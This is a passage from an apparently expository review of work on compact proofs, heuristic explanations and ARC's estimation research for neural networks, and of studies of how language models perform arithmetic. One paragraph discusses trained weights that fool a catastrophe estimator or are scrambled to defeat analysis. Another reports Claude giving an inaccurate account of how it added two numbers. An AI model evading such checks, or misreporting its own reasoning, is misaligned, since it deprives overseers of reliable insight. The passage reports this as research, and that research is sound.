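A stronger theorem could also supply the distance. If someone proved that, after a stated number of training steps, 99% of random starts lead to weights within a known distance of an idealised network, and that the network's margin is larger than that distance, the accuracy guarantee would cover networks that nobody had inspected. The theorems above don't prove this. He and colleagues prove rates for commutative groups, including that a neuron's phases align exponentially fast. But that proof assumes the neuron starts with only one irrep, and their proof that one irrep comes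 to dominate assumes the phases start aligned, so the two together don't give a rate for an ordinary random start. They also leave training on only part of the table as an open problem, although Yip, Wu and their colleagues trained their networks that way.

S5 presents a further obstacle because the certificate requires a neuron for every pair of vectors in a ρ-set. Under He and colleagues' simplified loss, each neuron develops independently, so nothing coordinates them to fill in missing pairs.

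## Unexplained error and standards weaker than proof

Some of the difference between trained weights and their explanation has no describable pattern. Gross and colleagues call this structureless error. A proof about a small network can assume that these errors do as much harm as possible and still give a useful bound. As a network gains parts, the assumed worst-case error grows much faster than the actual error usually does, so the bound can become vacuous even though the network still works well.

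### How small errors add up

Suppose that n parts of a network each change the right answer's lead by an amount e, either up or down. If all the errors are in the same direction, the total is n × e. If their directions are independent and equally likely to be up or down, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about e√n. This is because the square of the total contains n terms equal to e², plus products of pairs of different errors. Each product is as likely to be negative as positive, so the products average to zero and the average square is n × e².

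With e = 0.01, the two rules give:

| Number of errors | Typical total | Worst-case total |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 10,000 |

Suppose the right answer leads by 0.5 and each part has an error that raises or lowers that lead by 0.01. A worst-case proof has to assume that every error lowers the lead, so it succeeds with four parts, whose errors total 0.04, and fails with 100, whose errors total 1. If the 100 errors are independent and equally likely to go in either direction, they would typically change the lead by only 0.1, and the chance that they all go in the same direction is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹.

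A proof can't rely on those odds, because trained weights are fixed numbers and training may have aligned the errors. Adding up the actual errors for every input and candidate answer would amount to brute force, so the S5 verifier bounded their effect by a product of two vector lengths. With 128 neurons and errors unrelated to the hidden layer's output, the true effect on a given candidate is typically 1/√128, or about 9%, of this bound. In modular addition, too, the certified error bounds were more than ten times the true errors.

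Depth adds to the problem because each layer can amplify the errors it receives. If each of ten layers multiplies a vector by a large random matrix, scaled so that a typical vector keeps its length, each matrix can still roughly double the length of the vector it stretches most. A proof that bounds the layers separately must allow for growth by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. But the vector that one layer stretches most rarely emerges as the one that the next layer stretches most, so even the worst vector grows only about fivefold over all ten layers. Showing this requires multiplying the matrices together, which is the kind of calculation that short proofs are meant to avoid.

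### Attention in the maximum-of-four networks

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem in single-layer networks. In their maximum-of-four networks, a 64 × 64 table, the product of four matrices, determines how much attention each possible number gets from the last number. The strongest pattern in the table is that larger numbers get more attention. It is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern, so replacing the whole table with it causes little error.

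They also tried simplifying the matrices separately before multiplying them. Each simplification left a small error, but when they assumed that these errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the resulting accuracy bound was vacuous. Their account of what the attention head does was still just as true, but they had no way to show, with little computation, that the errors do not reinforce one another.

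Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases there is no short argument of this kind that a person could follow. They identify compounding structureless error as a key obstacle to compact proofs, and suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with typical-case ones.

### Presuming independence

That suggestion draws on work by the Alignment Research Center, which funded their project. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) try to formalise a kind of reasoning that mathematicians already use informally. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but it is a sensible guess if the digits behave like random ones. The presumption of independence is the rule that quantities are treated as unrelated until someone points out a relation between them.

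Christiano and colleagues propose a program called a heuristic estimator to apply this rule. It takes a mathematical expression and some arguments about it and returns a best guess at the expression's value, whereas a proof verifier takes a statement and a supposed proof and checks whether the proof is valid. New arguments can raise or lower the guess. An example in the Alignment Research Center's *Research update* amounts to estimating the sum of 20 unknown digits. With no information, each digit counts as 4.5 and the estimate is 90. An argument that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and another that the second is 4 lowers it back to 90. Given all 20 digits, the estimator should return the exact sum.

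For a neural network, the expression could be its accuracy and the arguments could describe structure in its weights. A heuristic explanation is an account of this kind, based on the assumption that no structure exists beyond what it describes. For the 100 errors above, it would give an estimated total of about 0.1. If someone then noticed that all the errors had the same sign, the estimate would rise to 1.

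Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the centre, explains in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) why it considers proof the wrong target. A proof has to allow for every interaction between parts of a network, including those irrelevant to the behaviour in question. It must also show that no harmful structure exists, and mathematicians find the absence of structure very hard to prove even for simple objects like the digits of π. Hilton therefore regards provable guarantees for large networks as unworkable in the long term.

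He adds that interpretability researchers already presume independence. For instance, Chris Olah and colleagues explained a curve-detecting neuron in an image network through its connections to an earlier curve detector. A proof would have to rule out the possibility that another neuron cancels the earlier one's effect. Researchers reasonably assume no such neuron exists unless someone finds one.

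The centre also produced a heuristic explanation of the networks that Gross and colleagues had studied. It roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them. Hilton reports that the resulting accuracy estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds were. Brute force had already established the true accuracy for inputs of four numbers. The comparison therefore supports the default assumptions for these networks, but it offers less assurance for a network that nobody can check exhaustively.

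### Surprise accounting

Compact proofs have separate measures for length and tightness. For heuristic explanations, Hilton proposes a single measure called surprise accounting, which asks how surprising a behaviour remains once someone has explained it:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Both terms are in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. The first term counts how often the explanation relies on something that just happens to be true. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is if the explanation is true.

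Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Its top and bottom halves both receive all eight inputs, and a final OR gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs. He compares four explanations:

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
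|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half faces an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each output is as uncertain as a fair coin toss, so 256 TRUEs carry 256 bits. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four input combinations. Stating that the final gate is an OR takes one bit and lowers the surprise of each output to log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits.

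The next step compares the 15 places where a wire in the top half corresponds to one in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one wire of each pair has a NOT gate, and in later layers either both have one or neither does. Describing this pattern takes 15 more bits. It implies that corresponding wires tend to carry opposite values, though the tendency halves at each layer as long as the AND and OR gates seem random. At the final gate the correlation is −0.125, which raises the chance of TRUE from 75% to 78.125%, barely enough to justify the extra bits.

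It becomes valuable once someone notices the seven pairs of AND and OR gates, which adds seven bits. "Not both A and B" means the same as "not A, or not B", so swapping AND with OR and negating the first-layer inputs turns the top half into its opposite. For any input, one half is therefore true, so the OR gate always outputs TRUE. This last explanation is a proof. The two before it only make the behaviour less surprising, but they earn partial credit on the same scale.

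The search for a better explanation can also stop when the total surprise on this scale equals the amount of selection that produced the behaviour, because there is then no reason to expect one. Hilton had built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and negating a copy of it, so he knew that no further pattern was likely.

The counts depend on which default one assumes. Noticing the OR gate takes one bit if AND and OR were the only options, but four bits if the designer could have used any of the 16 possible two-input gates. The natural default is much less obvious for trained weights, and the centre has not settled how to choose it.

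### AlgZoo

*AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that the Alignment Research Center released as test cases for full explanations. The center's researchers have spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These networks are recurrent, meaning they read the numbers one at a time and update the same hidden neurons after each one.

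| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

With two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the second-largest is the smaller. In a perfect version of the smallest network, the two hidden neurons would hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀) after the first input. The difference between these values is x₀. After the second input, the neurons would hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), so whichever neuron is active would show which number is smaller.

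The trained network only approximates this. The difference between its two output scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six regions the inputs lie in. In four regions, any inequality between the coefficients favours the right answer. In the other two, the coefficients need to be equal, and they match to about 1 part in 2¹¹. The researchers used this mismatch to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Random sampling would have needed tens of thousands of inputs to reach the same precision.

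They count about 40 bits of surprise in this explanation. The signs and sizes of the weights account for 14 bits, the inequalities in the four regions for 4, and the two near-equalities for 11 each. Their standard for full understanding is that the surprise matches how much training had to select the weights, and they think this explanation plausibly meets it.

Researchers have not managed to do the same for the 432-parameter network. Five of its 16 hidden neurons form a nearly separate circuit that tracks the largest number so far, both overall and with one recent number left out. This helps find the second-largest number, which becomes the maximum when the largest is left out. Using the same idea, the researchers built a network by hand with 22 hidden neurons and an accuracy of 99%. But most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have many more connections, and the researchers could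 not match them to the hand-built design. They also did not account for the approximation errors, which are more significant for the more complex neurons. Their description of part of the network is convincing, but they can't derive the network's accuracy from it.

Size alone doesn't explain the difficulty. By the formula given earlier, an S5 network with 128 neurons has more than 46,000 weights, about a hundred times this network's parameter count. But representation theory provided a complete list of candidate features for S5 in advance, and nobody has a similar list for finding the second-largest of ten numbers.

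The researchers have posed the 432-parameter network as a public challenge. A solution would estimate the network's accuracy from its structure at least as precisely as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. To exclude lucky guesses, they suggest averaging the error over copies of the network with noise added to the weights. For this and most of the larger AlgZoo networks, they would consider success a major breakthrough.

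### Estimating outputs without sampling

The challenge is one case of a general conjecture, the matching sampling principle, which the Alignment Research Center set out in 2025 in *Competing with sampling*. The conjecture is that, for any type of network, some method can estimate the average output at least as accurately as random sampling with the same amount of computation. The method may use an explanation about as long as the list of weights. It must also be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it can't assume unseen inputs behave like those it has tried.

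Suppose a network outputs 0 or 1, and a simple argument suggests that its average output is 0. We then check 100 of its 2ⁿ inputs, and all of them give 1. Sampling would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic method would estimate 100/2ⁿ, since there is no known reason for the other inputs to give 1 as well.

The centre wants such methods for events too rare to appear in a sample. For example, if an event requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to observe the event, whereas estimating the probabilities of the three conditions separately takes about 3 million.

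The centre's most developed result concerns networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate the average output over random inputs without running the network on any input. In outline, the method works like this:

1. The inputs are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum that enters a first-layer neuron is therefore also bell-shaped, and its variance is the sum of the neuron's squared weights, which is about 2 at their scaling.
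2. The average of a ReLU applied to such a sum has an exact formula, √(variance/2π), which gives about 0.56.
3. Multiplying these averages by the next layer's weights gives the average sum entering each neuron there. That sum combines many weakly related numbers, so it is again approximately bell-shaped, and the procedure repeats.
4. To correct the approximation, the method also tracks cumulants, which include variances, covariances and higher-order measures of how far a distribution departs from a bell curve.

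Tracking higher-order cumulants takes more computation and gives a more accurate estimate. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that, for networks n neurons wide, the computation this method needs to reach an average squared error of ε² grows as n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and an ε² at most on the order of 1/n². In experiments with ReLU networks of four hidden layers and 256 neurons per layer, the method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations.

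Mechanistic estimation did even better on rare events. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, it sometimes estimated probabilities to within 30% when they were a hundred times too small for sampling to detect with similar computation. However, the code often took longer to run than sampling because nobody had seriously optimised it for the hardware.

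Random weights are the easy case because they contain no learned structure that the default assumptions would miss. In Yip and colleagues' modular-addition networks, each neuron's output phase is twice its input phase. A method that treated the two phases as unrelated would calculate that the neurons' contributions cancel, and would predict no preference for the right answer. To handle such a network, the method needs an explanation that includes this relation, and the centre has no general way to find such explanations. In 2025 it reported substantial progress on two-layer networks with a trained second layer, but no complete solution.

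Even with random weights, the methods break down as networks get deeper, according to AIcrowd's contest page. The Alignment Research Center is offering at least $100,000 for improvements (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). Hilton (2025) reports in *Low probability estimation* that, on small language-model transformers, methods that use a network's internals beat plain sampling but not the best methods that ignore the internals.

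### What goes with certainty

A heuristic estimate can be wrong in either direction. If the three one-in-a-million conditions in the example always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate. A sound verifier can't overstate a network's accuracy, so the highest of several sound bounds is still sound. Choosing the highest of several heuristic estimates would favour those that were too high.

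Researchers found the missing neuron pairs in S5 because a worst-case bound has to account for them. An estimator that treated the gaps as harmless might have predicted the networks' near-perfect accuracy, and nobody would have looked further. Surprise accounting should in principle reveal such a gap, since accuracy that the explanation does not predict counts as remaining surprise, but only if the researcher honestly scores the assumption that the gaps are harmless.

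The centre has moved further from verification than the word "explanation" suggests. In *Competing with sampling*, the centre's researchers expect that explanations may be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to people. They also don't require the estimator to check an explanation's claims, because an algorithm would build the explanation while monitoring the network's training, and the accuracy guarantee would hold on average over training runs. This guarantees less about any particular network than a certificate does, but it could still be worth having where the only available certificate is vacuous.

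The hardest case is a network whose errors are not accidental. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes eventually to train networks to lower an estimated probability of catastrophe, but this training could find weights that fool the estimator. Cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that studying the finished code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher accepts that weights scrambled in this way would defeat analysis after training, and he sees this as a reason to record structure while training creates it.

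He defends heuristic reasoning with the conjecture that when an independence assumption fails, there is a structural reason that someone can add to the explanation. Christiano and colleagues' original question of how to accept good heuristic arguments without accepting spurious ones is still open, and the centre has no clear definition of "mechanistic". He also acknowledges that its researchers do not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which structure has to be identified and passed to an estimator. He writes that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

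## Do language models do arithmetic the way these networks do?

Even without proofs, modular-addition networks would be a useful guide to language models if both added numbers in the same way. Since 2024, several teams have looked inside language models doing arithmetic and found waves and circles like those in the small networks. The evidence that language models combine them in the same way is much weaker.

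Two networks can share features without sharing an algorithm. The clock and pizza algorithms, for example, both place numbers on circles but combine the points differently. Finding a circle in a language model therefore shows only that it shares a feature with these networks. To show that it shares an algorithm, a researcher has to explain how the model gets from the points for a and b to the point for a + b.

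The tasks also differ. The correct answer to 70 + 60 is 130 for a language model and 17 for a network that adds modulo 113. A circle with ten positions puts 14, 24 and 114 in the same place, so a language model that uses circles for ordinary addition also needs some way to represent how large a number is.

### Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) took GPT-2-XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, and trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260. The questions were worded like "Put together 15 and 93", and the trained model answered 99.74% of held-out questions correctly. They then converted each layer's output into scores for the possible answers and split those scores into waves. The strongest short waves repeated about every 2, 2.5, 5 or 10 numbers. For 15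 + 93, one layer gave higher scores to all even numbers, including the right answer, 108. Most of the MLP layers (the layers of hidden neurons) also gave higher scores to numbers close to 108.

To test whether the model needs these waves, they removed either the long waves or the short ones (periods up to about 10) and measured the accuracy again:

| Waves removed | From attention layers | From MLP layers | From both |
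|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.12% | 35.89% | 5.94% |
| Short | 78.36% | 98.10% | 27.08% |

Without long waves in the MLP layers, the model made errors of 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short waves in the attention layers, its errors were smaller than 6. The long waves therefore seem to supply the approximate size of the answer, while the short waves supply its last digit.

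This is good evidence that the model uses the same kind of features as the small networks, but not that it uses the same algorithm. Chughtai and colleagues could drop attention from their networks, whereas in GPT-2-XL the short waves mattered more in the attention layers than in the MLP layers. The filters show which layers pass the waves on, but not how any layer calculates them.

The waves also have a different origin. Modular-addition networks develop them by training on the task alone. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL from scratch only on sums, it developed no such waves, reached only 94.44% accuracy and was often off by one. The smaller GPT-2-small reached 53.95% from scratch. The number embeddings (the vectors that represent each number at the input) from a model already trained on general text did contain the waves, and GPT-2-small reached 100% in all five runs when they gave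 it those embeddings.

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced part of this difference to tokens, the chunks into which a model divides text. Suppose a model splits numbers into three-digit chunks and has to add 1,700 and 2,600. The last chunk of the answer is 300, which is 700 + 600 modulo 1000. Models trained from scratch on such sums have to solve a modular problem for each chunk, and they develop circles. If the whole answer fits in one token, as in the GPT-2-XL experiments, other strategies also work, and whether circles develop depends on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. This fits the results from small networks well, because circles reliably appear when the task contains modular addition.

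Fu and colleagues also found that peaks in the wave spectrum are universal among language models, but that only some combinations of data, architecture, tokens and optimiser arrange the numbers so that a simple linear rule can separate them into the corresponding groups. A peak at period 10 therefore does not guarantee that a model can easily read off a number's last digit.

For models whose weights are not public, the evidence is only indirect. Zhou and colleagues report that all of the errors they found in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 87% of those in Google's PaLM-2, were multiples of 10. They suggest that these models also use waves. But adding column by column and making a mistake in the tens column produces the same kind of error.

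The modular-addition studies did not predict the periods 2, 5 and 10, which presumably reflect decimal notation. A network that adds modulo 113 and uses frequency 14 has a wave that repeats about every 8.1 numbers, and another training run may use quite different frequencies. Zhou and colleagues cite Nanda and colleagues' result as agreeing with theirs, and present their own as an extension to a task that does not wrap around.

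### The helix

The strongest claim of a shared algorithm comes from Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They took their hypothesis, the clock algorithm, from the small networks and looked for it in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which have 6 to 8 billion parameters. These models correctly answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%, respectively, of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

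Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the model's internal state for a number a with nine functions: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this a generalised helix, because a helix combines a line with one circle and this combines a line with four. To test the formula in GPT-J, they ran the model on a sum a′ + b with a different first number, replaced the state for a′ with the one the formula predicts for a, and measured how much the score of the answer to a + b rose.

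| State inserted | Rise for a + b | Rise for a × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's actual state for a | 8.34 | 7.86 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 5.16 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 4.85 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 | 4.84 |

For addition, nine functions recover most of the effect of the full state, mainly because of the circles. For multiplication by 1.5, the helix is hardly better than a polynomial, so the state must contain something else that the model uses.

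A helix for a + b also fits the model's state at the end of the prompt, where the model produces the answer. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to this position. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the clock algorithm.

But Kantamneni and Tegmark did not find out how the MLP layers build the helix for a + b. They suspect the layers use the trigonometric addition formulas but, like Nanda and colleagues before them, could not isolate that calculation. This gap matters because a pizza mechanism produced clock-like scores in Yip and colleagues' small networks, so a helix for a + b could come from either mechanism. Pizzas differ from clocks in how the scores depend on a − b, but the formula that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to individual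 neurons has terms only for a, b and a + b. They acknowledge that the clock may be one of several methods the models use. At present, "clock" describes the inputs and outputs of the calculation but not the steps between them.

The account of GPT-J's neurons is also incomplete. GPT-J can answer 80% of the sums using about 1% of its neurons. Replacing the inputs to these neurons with the fitted waves gave about 75% of the performance that the real values gave. The patching experiments left out the fifth of sums that GPT-J gets wrong.

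### Rules of thumb

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama 3 models, and described them very differently. They argue that a language model uses a "bag of heuristics" for addition rather than a single procedure. For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama3-8B responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of all answers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Each adds a little to the score of the correct answer, 158, and together they make it the highest.

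They first found a circuit that accounts for 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the right answer. They then took the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers and matched 91% of them to at least one type of rule. A neuron matched a rule if the overlap between its strongest responses and the cases the rule covers met a threshold of 0.6. Accuracy was 95% before they switched off any neurons. Switching off all neurons of one type lowered it by an average of 29 percentage points on the sums to which the rule applies, and by less on other sums.

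The rules and the waves partly describe the same thing. A neuron that responds to even results follows a rule, but its response is also a wave with period 2. The response of a neuron that fires for results between 150 and 180 could be part of a long wave. Irreps and cosets overlapped similarly in the S5 networks. The two accounts disagree mainly about whether the neurons fit together in some regular way, as the doubled phases do in Yip and colleagues' networks. Nikankin and colleagues describe the combination as unordered, but sorting neurons into types one at a time could easily miss such a relation.

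Nikankin and colleagues' account does not explain Llama3-8B's mistakes very well. Sums the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than sums it got right, but those neurons contributed slightly less in total to the right answer. How strongly neurons respond therefore seems to matter more than how many rules apply. They also doubt that the modular-addition results extend to general-purpose models.

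In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a separate network to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers using features that are easier to interpret, and followed how these features affect one another. They found two parallel paths. One estimates that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is about 92, and the other computes that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, which together give 95. When they suppressed the last-digit features, the answer spread over a range of about five numbers, as we would expect if only the approximate path remained.

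The division into approximate size and last digit matches what Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL. This match is fairly independent support for their finding, because the method used on Claude does not assume waves. But the last-digit path looks like a memorised table, with separate features for different pairs of digits, whereas a clock would calculate every pair by the same rotation. If the table is real, Claude adds last digits with a different algorithm from the clock's. The researchers caution that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the calculation. They also found features that waves do not describe, such as one for numbers beginning with 95. The reconstruction has an average error of about 22% in the largest version for this model.

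The model uses the same features outside explicit sums. In a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, it predicts the year 1995 by adding the volume number to the year before the journal's first volume. Replacing the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the prediction to 1998. When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, as children learn at school, rather than the method it had used.

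### Months and weekdays

Calendar questions are a better test because they require modular addition. Six months after August is February, since 8 + 6 is 2 modulo 12. If language models use the small networks' algorithm anywhere, we might expect to find it here.

The first results were encouraging. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used an automated search for features with more than one dimension and found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in circles inside GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They reported that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to answer calendar questions, and that positions between two days correspond to times of day.

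Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested the obvious next hypothesis, that the model adds by moving around the circle. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it does not. For six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 as an ordinary sum and later converts 14 to February. They give several pieces of evidence:

- The MLP in layer 18 combines the month and the number of months, but a circle of months appears at that position only in layers 22 to 25.
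- Copying the relevant part of the model's state from "6+8=" into a question about months makes the model answer "February".
- Copying in the other direction makes it answer 14, or sometimes 114, but never a month. Nine and 21 remain distinct, although both correspond to September.

The last result is the strongest evidence against the hypothesis, because a network that added modulo 12 would not need to distinguish 9 from 21. Even for month questions that the model answered wrongly, the copied state gave the correct sum in 63% of cases, so the model often adds correctly but fails at the conversion.

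The circles of months and weekdays do exist where the question names the month or day. This may reconcile the two studies, since changing the circle there changes which day the model starts from, whatever method it uses to add. However, Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama-3.1-8B, and Mistral 7B could work differently.

The addition itself uses waves with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which include the four periods of the helix. Feucht and colleagues found that 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons, write these waves. Switching them off lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer lowered it only to 86%. That smaller drop came mainly from sums of two large numbers. The model uses the same 28 neurons for addition with months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

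They also fall into separate groups, one for each period, and the neurons in a group jointly produce the sum modulo that period. For 18 + 4, the period-5 and period-10 groups both produce 2. This is the closest match so far to the small networks, where the neurons also form one group per frequency. The match is only partial because each of Llama's neurons multiplies two signals together, one of which first passes through a smooth function similar to ReLU. In calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one signal from the month or day and the other from the number to be added. Yip and colleagues' integral explains how ReLU neurons work without such multiplication, so it may not apply to Llama.

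In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) cast doubt on the claim about times of day. They moved the internal state of three models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, steadily around the circle of weekdays. The effect on later layers was small near each day and large between days, as if the model had seven separate states. Mentioning a clock time shifted the state by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts. Moving the state along the circle hardly changed the hour that the model predicted in sentences about train times.

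This alone does not distinguish language models from the small networks, which also never receive a number between 5 and 6. The comparison depends on whether the model computes with the angle, and the evidence indicates that Llama does not when it answers calendar questions.

### No bounds so far

None of these studies uses its explanation to derive a lower bound on a language model's accuracy. They rely on patching, ablation and fits, the same kinds of evidence that supported both of the conflicting accounts of S5. Feucht and colleagues, for example, kept only 28 neurons in layer 18 but left the other layers intact, and they did not analyse how the model converts 14 to February.

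Kantamneni and Tegmark could run all 10,000 sums for one fixed wording, so the number of sums does not explain the lack of a bound. But each different wording requires another 10,000 runs, and the helix has not yet provided a way to avoid running them all.

*Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) describes a transformer that adds multi-digit numbers as fully verified, but that model was trained specifically for addition. The paper's standard for "verified" is also different. Researchers must check the algorithm and the circuit, including rare cases, until no known way of failing remains. Unknown failures could still exist, whereas a sound bound counts as an error any input it does not account for.

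Some later work does connect explanations to accuracy. According to *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, researchers can predict a model's arithmetic accuracy from how closely its output state follows the expected sine waves. Other work it summarises attributes errors in ten-digit sums to noise in the model's internal signal for carrying, which can make a digit wrong by one. The modular-addition networks have no counterpart to carrying, so studying them cannot fully explain long addition.

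## Can the verification carry over to language models?

A verifier could work on a language model even if the model does arithmetic in its own way. It needs an explanation of the particular network, and that explanation does not have to involve circles or irreps. Gross and colleagues, who include Rajashree Agrawal and Lawrence Chan, present compact proofs as a possible route to formal guarantees for larger and more capable models. The argument for this route has four premises:

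1. There is an exact statement to prove about the model.
2. The explanation captures enough of the model's structure that the rest cannot overturn the result.
3. The cost of checking grows slowly enough with the size of the model and its inputs.
4. Someone, or some program, can find the explanation.

All four were true of the 45 S5 networks with bounds of at least 95%. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a compact proof for a language model trained on ordinary text. Louis Jaburi, one of Wu's co-authors, gave a seminar on compact proofs that appeared online in February 2026, and its two readings were still the small-network papers by Gross and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues.

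### An exact statement to prove

Gross and colleagues prove lower bounds on a network's average score over a stated distribution of inputs. For addition, this average is the accuracy over all pairs of inputs. A bound of this form can use any other scoring rule that is defined exactly.

Nobody has an exact rule for "be helpful" or an exact description of what users will type. A developer could let a second network grade the replies. The theorem would then be that the first network's replies get high grades from the second, and its proof would have to cover the weights of both networks. A bad reply that the second network graded highly would count as a success.

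Narrower statements can be exact, for example that a model correctly adds any two numbers below 100 when the question has a fixed wording. But a guarantee of 95% average accuracy allows one failure in 20, and those failures could include every case where a mistake would be disastrous. When Filan raised this, Gross replied that the proofs already split the inputs into groups and bound the worst case in each. The same strategy can therefore give a dangerous group more weight, or limit the number of failures, although the bound may get much worse. This answers the objection only for groups of inputs that someone can define exactly, which excludes groups such as "requests that would help to build a weapon".

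One can also use the original network as the standard and prove that a simplified copy behaves the same way. This avoids having to define good behaviour, but the proof then doesn't show whether the behaviour is good.

### How much an explanation leaves out

In the S5 networks that fitted the ρ-set account, replacing all of the weights with the explanation lowered the loss. Explanations of language models are far less complete. Anthropic's reconstruction of Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average error of about 22%, and the waves fitted to GPT-J's addition neurons recovered about three quarters of those neurons' effect on a single arithmetic task. These figures measure different things, and neither can be converted into the share of a model's behaviour that has been explained.

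Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran into this problem with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a long list. The team spent much of 2024 on them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that newer designs reproduced the internal states more accurately, but that the team could not tell what a smaller error meant or how small the error needed to be.

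For a proof of accuracy, the error is small enough when it cannot exceed the margin, but language models often have tiny margins. If a model gives "the" a probability of 20% and "a" a probability of 19%, their scores differ by only ln(20/19), or about 0.05. Bounding the loss instead of the accuracy would avoid this problem. Gross and colleagues expect that to take only a little extra work, but Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound on the loss even for S5.

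Neel Nanda, who earlier reverse-engineered a network that performs addition modulo 113, leads the DeepMind team. His team now says that near-complete reverse engineering feels far out of reach, though it does not rule out that more time and investment would change this. According to *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, a forum summary of a podcast from July 2025, he does not see "a realistic world" in which researchers understand enough to give the robust guarantees some people want. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarises the more modest hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other techniques to fill the gaps.

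That could be very useful for monitoring a model but would do little for a worst-case proof. On a simple reading, 90% of 90% leaves about a fifth of the model's uses of its concepts undetected, and the proof would have to assume that all of these are as harmful as possible.

### The cost of checking

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and reads up to 1,024 of them at once, so it has about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ possible full-length inputs, far too many to check by brute force.

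The cubic strategy for the maximum-of-four networks scales much better. The number of operations it needs grows as v³k², where v is the vocabulary size and k the input length. For GPT-2's vocabulary and input length, this is about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, leaving out constant factors, which is less than a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-3. So a realistic vocabulary and input length do not by themselves make a proof require too much compute.

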